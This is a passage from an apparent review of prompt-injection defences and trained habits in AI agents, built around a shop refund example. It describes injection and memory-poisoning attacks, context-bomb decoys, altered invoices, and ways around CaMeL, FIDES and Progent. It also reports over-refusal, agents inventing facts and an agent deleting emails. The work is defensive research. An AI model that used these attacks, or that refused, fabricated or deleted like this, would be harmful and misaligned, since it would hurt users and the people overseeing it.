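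Li and Zhao's choice of prompts exaggerates this result. They picked 160 of the 289 attacks because an original model had refused them and a defended one had complied, and they looked for harmless passages with the opposite pattern, so the original model was bound to look good. Mistral refused only 12.8% of the attacks before training, 18.0% after StruQ and 6.6% after SecAlign, although its false refusals rose from zero to 54.5% and 36.1%. Li and Zhao acknowledge that the set can show what kinds of failure occur but not how common they are.

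They attribute both problems to keywords, which fits the false refusals well. Llama 3 with StruQ refused about 70% of harmless passages containing words such as "ignore" or "override", whatever the subject. With SecAlign, it refused 3% of such passages on general subjects and 45% of those on security, as if it had learned to react to a combination of cues.

Reliance on keywords explains the missed attacks less well. Attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions got past StruQ 68% of the time and SecAlign 75% of the time, compared with 73% to 86% for attacks that used indirect requests or encoded text. A model that had learned to spot familiar attack wording should have caught at least the open attacks. Another possible explanation is that the fine-tuning weakened refusals the model had learned earlier.

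Defence training doesn't always reduce performance this much. Llama 3.1 with Meta SecAlign lost almost nothing in the agent tasks, although Li and Zhao compared it with the original Llama 3 rather than the Llama 3.1 it came from. They recommend training on complete agent runs and on more varied attacks and harmless cases, but they didn't test this. Guo and colleagues' results support the idea, since adding tasks to IH-Challenge that penalised needless refusals removed most of the over-refusal and reduced robustness only slightly.

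### Tracing a misfire to its examples

Companies assemble a model's later training from many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) show in *Chunky Post-Training* that models also learn accidental features of these datasets, such as vocabulary or the form of the questions. They built one tool to find the resulting misfires and another to trace them to the training data.

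The first tool, SURF, starts from a description of a misfire, such as refusing a harmless request, and a long list of attributes a prompt might have, such as being in Russian or being about cars. It samples up to five attributes, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. The model under test answers, and a judge model scores how badly the answer misfires, from 0 to 100. SURF keeps the prompts with the highest scores and gives each attribute a the weight

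w(a) = Σⱼ sⱼ

where the sum runs over the kept prompts that have attribute a, and sⱼ is the score of prompt j. In the next round SURF samples attributes with high weights more often, so the search concentrates on whatever sets off the misfire. It needs only the model's answers, which means that outsiders can run it on commercial models.

In an example that closely resembles the refund case, a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a function called purchaseVoucher that worked like an existing one called getInvoiceList. The model refused, calling the request dangerous and probably illegal. In another example, Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 5 + 8 = 13 and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Haiku's errors depended heavily on small changes in wording. When Murray and colleagues asked "Is 2+5=7?", it wrongly said no every time, but it never did so when they asked "Isn't 2+5=7?"

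When SURF searched for needless refusals, all 75 of its final prompts produced one in Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini, but only 1% did in Opus 4.5. These numbers come from a search for failures, so they don't estimate how often the models refuse ordinary customers, and the models date from 2025. But when Murray and colleagues reworded the best prompts and ran each version 100 times, the failures recurred, generally at rates in the tens of percent.

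To find causes, they needed a model with public training data, and chose Tülu 3 from the research institute Ai2. It refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13. A search of its training data found several examples in which the assistant declined to give technical details of that phone, and the model had apparently learned to refuse questions about the phone rather than that kind of question. Tülu 3 also wrote computer code in reply to formally worded questions unrelated to code. The second tool, TURF, finds the training responses most similar to a misfire and counts the features their prompts share. It traced the unwanted code to formal vocabulary. For instance, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

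Murray and colleagues then tested a cause directly by changing the training data. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples correct a false premise, as in a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also denied true premises, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When they retrained the model with added examples of true premises and normal answers, it denied true premises less often and still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

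This is the clearest evidence that varied training can narrow a habit's trigger without removing the habit. The shop could vary its own training by adding examples of refunds the agent should pay, such as small ones and approved ones. It would also need examples of large unapproved payments under other names. The experiment measured false alarms and familiar cases, but not disguised cases like these.

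### Correcting a habit with a written rule

A developer who can't retrain the model may still be able to correct its misfires through the prompt. Murray and colleagues reran SURF on Claude models with the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes for them. The search found far fewer misfires, and the remaining ones were harder to reproduce. Here written instructions restrained a trained habit, the opposite of what we would expect from the hypothesis.

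It isn't clear that the rules in the prompt reduced the false denials. In a separate test on Tülu 3, almost any text placed before the question reduced them, including unrelated conversations and even examples of false denials. Murray and colleagues suggest that extra text makes the context less like the short, isolated questions in the training data. If that is the reason, a long system prompt would weaken useful habits as well as harmful ones, and a refund habit that a shop trained on single messages might disappear in long conversations.

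### Setting off a refusal on purpose

If a model refuses whenever it reads certain text, anyone who can put that text in front of it can make it stop. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) reports a test of this idea as a defence. Tracebit sells decoys, such as fake passwords that raise an alert when an intruder reads them. In one decoy, it hid a short text on a subject chosen to trigger safety refusals in attackers' AI agents.

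The agents worked in a simulated company account on Amazon's cloud service, with about 300 resources and ten deliberate weaknesses. They ran on two Western models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three Chinese ones, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek 4 Pro and GLM 5.2. Each agent started with limited access and was told to explore the account and do as much as it could without destroying anything. Tracebit scored 152 runs, some in an account without decoys and the rest in an identical account with one decoy added.

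| Outcome of the run | Without the decoy | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Agent also planted a lasting way back in | 36% | 1% |
| Agent exploited at least one weakness | 91% | 15% |

Opus 4.8 went from full access in 93% of runs to none. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected, but the share of its runs that exploited any weakness still fell from 80% to 22%. The text's subject had to suit the model. Text on dangerous biology stopped the leading Western models, while text on politically sensitive subjects in China worked better on Chinese models run by Chinese providers.

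The effect is large, but its cause is uncertain. Tracebit never ran the agents against a decoy with ordinary contents, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the text from the effect of finding a trap. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), Tracebit's own announcement, mentions that in the company's earlier tests a warning about possible deception already made agents less likely to reach the worst outcomes. Some of the refusals may also not come from trained habits. Tracebit attributes them to the model or its provider, and its illustration of a DeepSeek run ends with what looks like an error message from a content filter, so code outside the model could have stopped some of the runs.

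The agents' operators also had no chance to respond. Tracebit tested many texts on agents beforehand and kept the ones that worked. It doesn't expect the technique to stop attackers completely. Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* points out that context bombing works only on agents that have guardrails, and predicts that more attackers will run models without them.

Tracebit found that texts that stop a model in a short prompt mostly fail in the middle of an attack, after the agent has read tens of thousands of tokens, so it had to search for texts strong enough to work there. This agrees with Murray and colleagues' finding that surrounding text weakens a misfire.

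Tracebit cites an earlier report by Socket, another security company, of malicious software packages containing text meant to make AI tools refuse to analyse them. Someone could use the same method against the shop by adding a note to an order that makes the agent stop before paying a refund the customer is owed. The agent would pass an ordinary test of the refund limit because it paid out no money. The attack success rate would show the problem only if the testers counted a forced refusal as one of the attacker's goals.

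### Habits that override legitimate instructions

A habit can also fire on a familiar cue even when an instruction explicitly rules it out. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, studied this in models trained to reason at length before answering. They altered 84 mathematics problems and wrote 80 variants of well-known puzzles so that the usual method gives the wrong answer.

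One puzzle alters the Fibonacci problem, in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the puzzle, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model treated this as too trivial, reinterpreted the infertility as temporary, and calculated the usual sequence. In another case, the prompt included a statement that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, and the model treated this as a typo.

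To separate this from misunderstanding, Jang and colleagues had a language model check whether the first part of each written solution reflected the altered conditions. They then calculated accuracy only for the solutions that passed. The table shows the results on the puzzles.

| Model | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74.3% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.2% | 38.5% |
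| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 66.2% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1% | 69.4% |

Long reasoning usually made results worse, though Gemini was barely affected. To see how the familiar method takes over, Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of a model's solution with the standard solution to the original problem and the correct solution to the altered one. Accuracy fell sharply only once about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the standard solution. In wrong solutions, the share of such paragraphs grew as the reasoning went on.

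Telling the model to stop doing this helped only a little. Jang and colleagues tried three hints on Qwen3-32B, including one that the problem contained no errors. Accuracy on altered competition problems rose from 33% to between 38% and 45%, a gain within the margins of error. Cutting the reasoning short raised accuracy on the altered problems to 54% but lowered it on the original problems from 75% to 31%, because the model solves ordinary problems with the same long reasoning that causes the misfire.

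*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a simpler habit that instructions fail to change. GPT-OSS-120B answered 62% of medical questions with a single token, such as the letter of the correct option. It gave several steps of reasoning on 99% of questions about the sentiment of a text, so it could explain its answers but did so reliably only for certain tasks.

These models are old, and nobody trained the solution patterns as safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of how often a refund habit would behave this way. But they raise a problem for the hypothesis, because an agent whose habit makes it ignore text in the context will ignore the developer's text as well as an attacker's. If the shop lowers its limit to $50, an agent that has practised with a $100 limit on thousands of cases might treat the new figure as a mistake. ACT-R's compiled rules have the same drawback.

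### What later training can undo

A developer might respond to all these misfires by training the model again. Each new round changes the same weights that produce the existing habits, and the loss normally measures performance only on the new examples. Training can therefore weaken an old safeguard without any sign in the loss, unless the developer includes examples where the safeguard should apply or penalises the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour.

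Murray and colleagues followed several accidental habits through the later stages of Tülu 3's training. Some grew stronger and some weaker, but none disappeared, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which would change. They also found such habits in all three sizes of the model, up to 405 billion parameters.

In one of Li and Zhao's tests, a model's useful habit of refusing attacks weakened after training that was meant to make it safer. On a set of 1,000 prompts, half of them attacks, the original Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.6% of the attacks, while the version with Meta SecAlign refused 68.0%. This comparison is more reliable than their figures for Llama 3, because they didn't select these prompts for showing a decline. The loss is small compared with the one that Baines and colleagues caused by replacing 2% of their training examples.

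A shop that retrains its agent to handle new products should therefore repeat its refund tests, with large payments under several names and with refunds the agent should pay.

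## Are written skills and remembered workflows habits?

A shop that doesn't want to retrain its agent can let the agent keep notes. After a successful refund, the program saves the steps and gives them to the model when another customer asks for a refund. These saved routines build up through repetition, as habits do, and many papers call them procedural memory. But the model still has to read a saved routine to follow it.

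### From a finished task to a stored routine

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, built an early system of this kind for agents that use websites. When the agent finishes a task, a language model judges whether it succeeded. If so, a model picks out the parts of the run that are likely to come up again and replaces their details with placeholders, so that a search for dry cat food becomes a search for {product-name}. Each saved workflow has a short description of its goal and a list of steps, each with the state of the page, the reasoning and the action. The program adds the workflow to the agent's context for later tasks on the same website. New workflows can extend old ones. For example, the agent used its workflow for finding a place on a map to build one for finding the place's zip code.

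The gains were large for the models of the time. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five websites, GPT-4 with workflow memory completed 35.5% of tasks. The best earlier agent without human-written help for those sites had completed 23.5%. On a second benchmark, Mind2Web, the agent got 45.1% of single steps right, up from 36.2% for an earlier agent, which is the reported relative gain of 24.6%. It completed only 4.8% of whole tasks, up from 2.0%.

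In *Memp*, Fang, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared ways of building, retrieving and updating such a memory. Their best version kept both the full record of a successful run and a short script summarising it. In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, this version raised GPT-4o's success rate on the test tasks from 42% to 78% and cut the average run from about 24 steps to 15. The memory improved most when the program rewrote a routine that had led to a failure, instead of only adding new routines.

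On TravelPlanner, a test of travel planning, the memory improved GPT-4o's plans on common sense but lowered its score on hard constraints, the requirements a plan may not break, from 12.9 to 9.8. With the short scripts alone, the score fell to 5.5. The effect varied by model: Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score also fell slightly, while Qwen2.5-72B's nearly doubled with the full memory. Still, the results show that a stored routine can make an agent quicker and better at most of its work but worse at keeping to limits, such as a refund limit.

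Better models and newer memory systems have since overtaken both. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, found that DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 94% of ALFWorld tasks with no memory at all, though in a different set-up from the one Fang and colleagues used for GPT-4o. They then tested the same agent with several kinds of memory on eight sets of tasks, including one involving customers and orders at a simulated shop. Their own system, WikiTrace, links each saved lesson to the complete record of the run it came from and to a diagnosis of that run. The agent starts with all the lessons and can open the records to check a lesson.

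| Memory | Average score over eight sets | Shop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| ExpeL (a list of rules) | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 81.6 | 85.5 |
| ReasoningBank (general strategies) | 81.7 | 86.4 |
| WikiTrace's lessons without the records | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 88.2 |

The three older systems added about two points at most, and none of them helped in the shop. WikiTrace's small lead there is within the variation between trials. With another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the agent scored lower on average with Agent Workflow Memory than with no memory. WikiTrace's designers ran the comparison and didn't include Memp.

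### Why a stored routine is still an instruction

Retrieval puts stored memory back into the model's active context, as Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory systems. Wang and colleagues write the agent's next action as

a = L(q, M + W, o)

where L is the language model, q the task, M the text already in memory, W the saved workflows and o what the agent currently observes. A customer's demand or a note on an order is part of o, so the workflows have to compete with it for influence, just as the system prompt does.

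Putting a routine into code doesn't make it procedural if the model only reads the code. When Wang and colleagues rewrote the actions in their workflows from code into plain sentences, the share of correct steps barely changed (45.1% and 45.4%). Unlike a trained habit, written memory can also be given directly to another model. When Fang and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, the memory that GPT-4o had built up, it completed 5% more of the travel tasks and needed fewer steps.

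The program has to find a routine before it can use it. Memp converts tasks into vectors of numbers and chooses the saved task whose vector is closest to the new one's. Krishnan (2025), in *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents*, tested such searches separately from the rest of the agent. They worked well for tasks with familiar objects and much less well for tasks with new ones. The vectors captured which words a procedure contained but largely lost their order, so "ask the manager, then pay" and "pay, then ask the manager" would have almost the same vector. Summaries that left out the specific objects transferred better to new ones. Krishnan used one small embedding model, and a stronger one might narrow the gap. Still, the program could fail to load a stored refund routine when a customer asks for a "goodwill credit", much as that wording could fail to trigger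 a habit tied to the word "refund".

Even when the routine is in the context, the agent may carry out its steps and ignore what it finds. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, a 2026 paper, reports results for eight models on MIRAGE, a benchmark of 750 web decision tasks. Guidance on how to proceed made the agents investigate better, but it didn't improve their decisions when the evidence contradicted their first impression. In 12.6% of runs, the agents supported their final decision with invented facts. A shop's agent could likewise follow its routine, look up an order, read that the customer has already had a refund, and issue another.

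Repeated use of a stored routine does not change the model's weights. A routine that has handled many refunds is more likely to suit the next one, and a program can rank it higher in a search. But because the model is stateless, it reads the routine the hundredth time exactly as it did the first, and an attacker who can persuade it to abandon the routine on day one can still do so on day one hundred. The exception is when the context also holds a record of many earlier runs, because models tend to continue patterns they see, as Gemma 2 2B did in Schmied and colleagues' button game. An attacker who can add to that record could exploit the same tendency.

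### Skills that run as code

Some stored routines carry out steps as well as describe them. Wang and colleagues also wrapped each workflow in a function, so that one call to a login workflow clicks the boxes, types the username and password, and submits the form. The model doesn't reread or reconsider the steps in between, so this version is more like ACT-R's compiled rule than a page of instructions.

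The agents called these functions in only 18.5% of tasks, and the share of correct steps rose by just over one percentage point. Fixed steps also failed when a website did something unexpected. On one travel site, typing "New York" opens a list of nearby airports, and a function that enters all the details in one go can't choose from that list.

If the shop's agent had a refund function that always asked the manager before paying large sums, a customer would find it hard to avoid that check once the function had started. But the model decides whether to call the function. If the agent can also call the basic payment function, a customer only has to persuade it to use that instead. The protection is complete only if code outside the model stops the agent from calling the payment function directly, which turns the skill into an enforced routine.

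### Steering the model instead of giving it text

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, tried to apply stored routines without putting them into words. They were responding to agents that retrieve the right workflow and then skip some of its steps. Their program saves the model's internal activations from successful and failed attempts at a task, or from the useful and useless steps of a failed attempt. For a new task, it finds the most similar old ones and computes the main direction v in which the good activations differ from the bad. It then adds this vector inside the model each time the model produces a token:

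h̃ = h + αv

Here h is the model's activation at a chosen layer without the push, and α sets the strength of the push. The push doesn't change the weights or lengthen the context.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on small open models with four benchmarks, covering household tasks, online shopping, science experiments and simple navigation. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | No memory | Steering | Text workflows | Both |
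|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM3-4B | 22.6 | 28.9 | 32.7 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1 | 31.4 | 34.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.6 | 36.3 | 37.9 | 41.9 |

Steering helped all three models, but written workflows helped more on average, and the two together worked best. On the navigation tasks, however, written workflows lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 11.7 to 10.4, while steering raised it to 14.3. Choosing a vector to suit the task was important, since a fixed vector computed from the whole dataset lowered Qwen3-8B's average to 22.8 with one method and raised it only to 31.9 with another.

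Of all the stored forms, this one is closest to a habit, because the routine isn't written in the context, where a customer could dispute it. The four benchmarks don't test whether it is harder to override, since they measure success at ordinary tasks, with nobody trying to talk the agent out of its routine. An attacker's words would still affect h, and could push it far enough in another direction to outweigh αv. The program also selects v by comparing the new task with old ones, so the wording of a request might change which routine it applies.

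The method also needs access to the model's internals, as does Zeng and colleagues' adjustment of attention heads. It applies the same vector throughout a task, which Zhao and colleagues list as a weakness. The vector might keep pushing the agent to ask the manager after the manager has approved the refund. Staff also can't read the vector to check whether it contains a limit of $100 or $50.

### When the routine is wrong

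A stored routine can make an agent fail at something it could already do. Lee and colleagues measure this as

Regression = P(failure with memory | the agent usually succeeds without it)

Some of these failures would happen anyway, because agents are inconsistent. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved. With the older memory systems, the rate was about the same or higher. WikiTrace's lessons alone reduced it to 6.5%, and access to the records reduced it to 4.5%. A good memory can therefore make an agent more consistent as well as more capable.

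To find out how memory causes failures, Lee and colleagues collected 355 failed runs on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a run of the same task without memory to find where they diverged. It traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 20% of all failures. In the other failures traced to memory, the agent applied a valid item where it didn't belong (12% of all failures), misused it (13%), or followed it when the memory held a better one (8%). The remaining failures had no visible link to memory. These labels depend on the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused the failure.

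In one case, an agent's memory contained a rule that a task with a lamp was finished once the object was beside the lit lamp. The run that had produced the rule contradicted it, but the agent followed the rule and failed. The program's only information about the earlier run was that it had succeeded, and the rule was a model's guess at the reason.

Saving only successful runs doesn't solve this. Agent Workflow Memory saves only successful runs, and while just 2 of its 68 failures came from a wrong item, 24 came from valid items that the agent misused. The shop could easily run into the same problem. Suppose the agent correctly pays a $40 refund, and the program saves "open the order, check the return, pay {amount}". The routine leaves out the manager because that refund didn't need one, but the placeholder also accepts $180. If the agent follows the routine for a $180 refund, it will break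 the rule even though nobody has attacked it.

To address this, WikiTrace prompts the agent to open a lesson's source when the lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, and whenever an action fails. In runs where the agent did so, what it read changed its plan 43% of the time. The whole system cost 17% more per task than giving the lessons alone. However, the model still chooses whether to check, and it has little reason to check a lesson that looks complete and agrees with the others. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies the wider problem of how agents cope with imperfect guidance. Its benchmark is also called MIRAGE, but is unrelated to the one on web investigations.

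### Malicious skills and poisoned memories

An attacker can also plant a wrong routine. A malicious skill comes from an outside author, perhaps through a public registry, and hides a harmful step among useful ones. A poisoned memory is an entry that the agent's own program saves after the agent reads an attacker's text. In the shop, this text might be a note on an order stating that returns from a certain address no longer need approval.

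Saving such a note can raise its authority. When the agent first reads the note, it is part of a tool result, which has the lowest rank in the instruction hierarchy. If the program distils the note into a workflow and loads it through the system prompt, which Wang and colleagues describe as a usual place for memory, the same claim now has a much higher rank. The rewriting may also remove the odd phrasing that would have helped the model recognise an attack. A model that follows the hierarchy perfectly would then obey the attacker, because the program has presented the attacker's text as part of the system prompt.

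Checking routines before use catches some of this. Badhe and colleagues note that developers can verify a skill only partly in advance, and the systems they compare range from running tests on each new skill to no check at all. They also give a rule for permissions. A skill s may activate in state x only if

Tₛ ⊆ T_permitted(x)

that is, if every tool the skill declares is one that the agent may currently use. This would stop a refund skill that also wanted to send email. It wouldn't stop one that leaves out the manager's approval, because that skill uses only the payment function, which the agent needs for its job.

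The memory experiments described above tested ordinary tasks and mistakes, so they don't measure how often such attacks work. The 52% that Lee and colleagues report is a share of failures, not the rate at which agents obey a bad entry. Their paper also cites research in which reusing experience from harmless tasks made agents behave less safely, so a memory store may need checking even if no outsider can write to it.

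The attack success rates in earlier sections can't fill the gap, because they cover a single task. With a poisoned memory, the damage comes later. Let w be the probability that the program saves the planted text, r the share of later tasks that load it, and f the probability that the agent follows it once loaded. Over n later tasks, the expected number that go wrong is

w × n × r × f

As an invented example, suppose the program saves one planted note in twenty, loads it in a tenth of later tasks, and the agent follows it half the time. Over 1,000 tasks, each planted note causes 2.5 wrong payments on average, and each note that is saved causes 50. A test that checks only whether money moved on the day of the attack would record no successes. Testers need to plant the text in one session and look for its effects in later ones.

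Good routines are worth storing because they persist. For example, after deleting Summer Yue's emails, OpenClaw saved a rule about asking first. But a false rule in the same memory file would last just as long, and the agent would have no reason to treat it differently.

WikiTrace's links would help staff find out where a false rule came from, but they may not protect the agent. The original record contains the attacker's note, so an agent that opens it to check a suspicious lesson reads the note again, this time as evidence for the lesson.

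A written skill or remembered workflow is easier to repair than a trained habit. Han and colleagues rate memory outside the model as the easiest to trace, restrict and delete, and memory in the weights as the hardest. A shop that finds a poisoned entry can remove it quickly, without retraining. It should also look for routines the agent built on that entry, since deleting the original leaves the false step in every workflow that copied it.

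## What does fixing the sequence of actions in code protect?

Unlike a saved routine, an enforced routine works whether or not the model follows it, because ordinary code runs or checks each step. Researchers have built several enforced routines to defend against prompt injection. Some fix only the order of the steps, while others also check the data that goes into each step.

### Planning before reading

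*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called plan-then-execute. The model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, then lists the tool calls that should complete the request before it reads any web page, email or file. The program saves this list and can check it against fixed rules before anything runs, a step described in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025). Code then makes the calls in order. The model may use the results to fill in blanks in later calls, but the code rejects any call that isn't on the list.

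In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss's address, with the email body to be filled in later. Someone who planted instructions in a calendar entry can't make the assistant delete files or write to a different address, because the program fixed both calls before the model read the entry. But the planted text can still change what the email says.

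A stricter design, the action selector, never shows the model the results of its actions. The model only matches a request to one of a few prepared actions, such as sending a customer a link to their last order. Text planted in an order can't affect the model, but the agent also can't use the order's details to decide whether a coat qualifies for a refund.

A fixed plan similarly works only when the steps don't depend on data the agent has yet to read. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call a task data-independent if the same sequence of calls and the same final response solve it whatever the data are. They classified the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo and found that 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks and 44% of the banking tasks were data-dependent. Refunds are also data-dependent, since the agent has to look up the order before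 it knows whether to pay, ask the manager or decline.

### CaMeL and the origin of each value

A plan can handle such choices if it is a program instead of a list, as in CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025. CaMeL uses two models, an arrangement Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text, such as an email, and extracts the details the program needs.

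An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It uses named variables to store whatever the quarantined model extracts. The privileged model can write "send the message to the address in this variable" but never receives the address, so an attacker can't use that variable to pass instructions to the privileged model.

The attacker can still change the values. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that builds on CaMeL, explains how CaMeL handles this. CaMeL's interpreter attaches two tags to every value, one for its sources and one for who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. For example, a policy could deny any email whose recipient isn't allowed to read the attached file.

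*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Its designers demonstrated two ways to leak private information past the checks, one of which relies on errors that the attacker triggers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove in advance where information will go.

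### FIDES and information-flow labels

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses labels in place of CaMeL's tags. In its simplest form, it labels each piece of data as either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). When the program combines several pieces, the result is untrusted if any of them was. Costa and colleagues write this operation as ⊔, so T ⊔ U = U.

A language model mixes everything it reads, so once an ordinary agent has read a stranger's email, any later tool call might reflect that email, and the program has to label the call untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results in variables. The model sees only the variable's name, so its context keeps the label T (trusted). If it needs something from the hidden text, it can query a quarantined model and pass the answer on without reading it.

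For a tool f with arguments 1 to n, the strict version of the rule for consequential actions is

ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

where ℓ_f is the label of the decision to call the tool and each ℓᵢ is the label of an argument. The payment goes ahead only if the decision and all the details come from trusted sources.

When a decision depends on the hidden text, Costa and colleagues propose letting the model read a very short answer, such as a yes or no to whether an email asks for a meeting. A single word can't carry an attacker's instructions, but the attacker may only need to change that word. If the shop's agent asks the quarantined model whether a note on the order shows the manager's approval, a forged note can turn "no" into "yes" and release the money. The program should instead look for the approval in a record that only the manager can change.

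Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, 152 planted instructions succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off. With the checks on, the count was zero, meaning that no attack violated the policy. That count excludes a few attacks that the benchmark scored as successes, including some that the policy permitted, such as adding a calendar event with no participants.

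The table shows the share of user tasks completed without an attack, using the reasoning model o1.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack (team chat) | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Simple average | 84.0% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

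Costa and colleagues emphasise the comparison between the last two columns, where hiding data in variables recovers about 16 points. A team deciding whether to add the checks would instead compare the first column with the last, where the average falls by 23 points. The paper also reports a loss of only 6.3%, but that is for FIDES without its checks. Banking loses 40 points. Many of its tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it, such as rescheduling a payment, and the policy blocks these by design because it can't distinguish the user's own instructions in a file from an attacker's.

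These models are old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes with variables, but they still wouldn't complete the tasks that the policy is meant to block.

### An invoice with a changed account number

Suppose an employee of the shop asks the agent to pay the coat supplier's latest invoice, which arrived by email. The plan is to read the invoice and pay the stated amount to the stated account. As a program, it looks like this, where "extract" is a question to the quarantined model:

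```
invoice = read_file("invoice")
amount  = extract("amount due", invoice)
account = extract("account number", invoice)
send_money(account, amount)
```

An attacker who has intercepted the email replaces the account number with their own. The invoice contains no instructions, so neither model has anything suspicious to detect. Plan-then-execute still works as intended, in that the program runs the same four lines in the same order, but the money goes to the attacker.

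Labels alone don't stop this either. The decision to send money is labelled T because it came from the employee's request, while the amount and account number are labelled U. In their tests, Costa and colleagues used a looser rule for payments that checks only ℓ_f and ignores the arguments, which would let the altered invoice through. The strict rule would block it, but it would also block every genuine invoice, since the program can't verify that an invoice is genuine.

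A more useful rule sets a separate trust requirement for each argument. Costa and colleagues give the example of a messaging tool that requires a trusted recipient but accepts untrusted text. For the invoice, the rule would require a trusted account number but allow an untrusted amount. The plan would then take the account number from the shop's own supplier records.

| Rule for the payment | Invoice with altered account | Honest invoice, known supplier | Honest invoice, new supplier |
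|---|---|---|---|
| Only the steps must match the plan | Pays the attacker | Pays | Pays |
| Account and amount must both be trusted | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Account must come from the supplier records | Pays the real supplier | Pays | Blocked |

The third rule also blocks legitimate work. The agent can't pay a new supplier's first invoice, or a supplier that has really changed banks, until an employee updates the records. It also can't carry out a request to "pay everything that came in this week", because it would have to look up each account using the supplier's name from the invoice, and FIDES labels the result of a lookup untrusted if any input was untrusted. The employee has to name the supplier in the request.

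The rule doesn't protect the amount. Someone who changes $1,200 to $12,000 can still make the shop overpay its supplier, unless another rule sets a limit or compares the invoice with the purchase order. And if an attacker can edit the supplier records, the system will label the account number as trusted even though it may be false.

### Progent and rules on single calls

Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, introduced, doesn't track where data came from. It checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules, and blocks any call that no rule allows. For the shop, the rules might be

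allow refund when amount ≤ 100

forbid refund when amount > 100

Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it. When Progent blocks a call, it can stop the agent, refer the decision to a person or return an error message so that the agent tries something else. The shop would want it to refer large refunds to the manager.

An agent that handles many kinds of request needs different permissions for each, and nobody could write all the rules by hand. Progent therefore has a language model write an initial policy from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. For instance, if an email shows that the agent needs to post on Slack, the model proposes adding the Slack tool.

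A planted instruction could also lead the model to propose a harmful permission. Progent limits this with a solver, a program that compares two policies mathematically. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. If

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

then the new policy P′ allows nothing that the old one didn't, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion and needs approval. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a person wouldn't have to approve many.

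With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many user tasks as before. The initial policy, without updates, lowered the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion of it, no attack succeeded.

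Shi and colleagues measured the 1.0% rate with every expansion approved automatically, to represent a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore did not contribute to the low rate, which depended on GPT-4o writing sensible policies after it had read the attacker's text.

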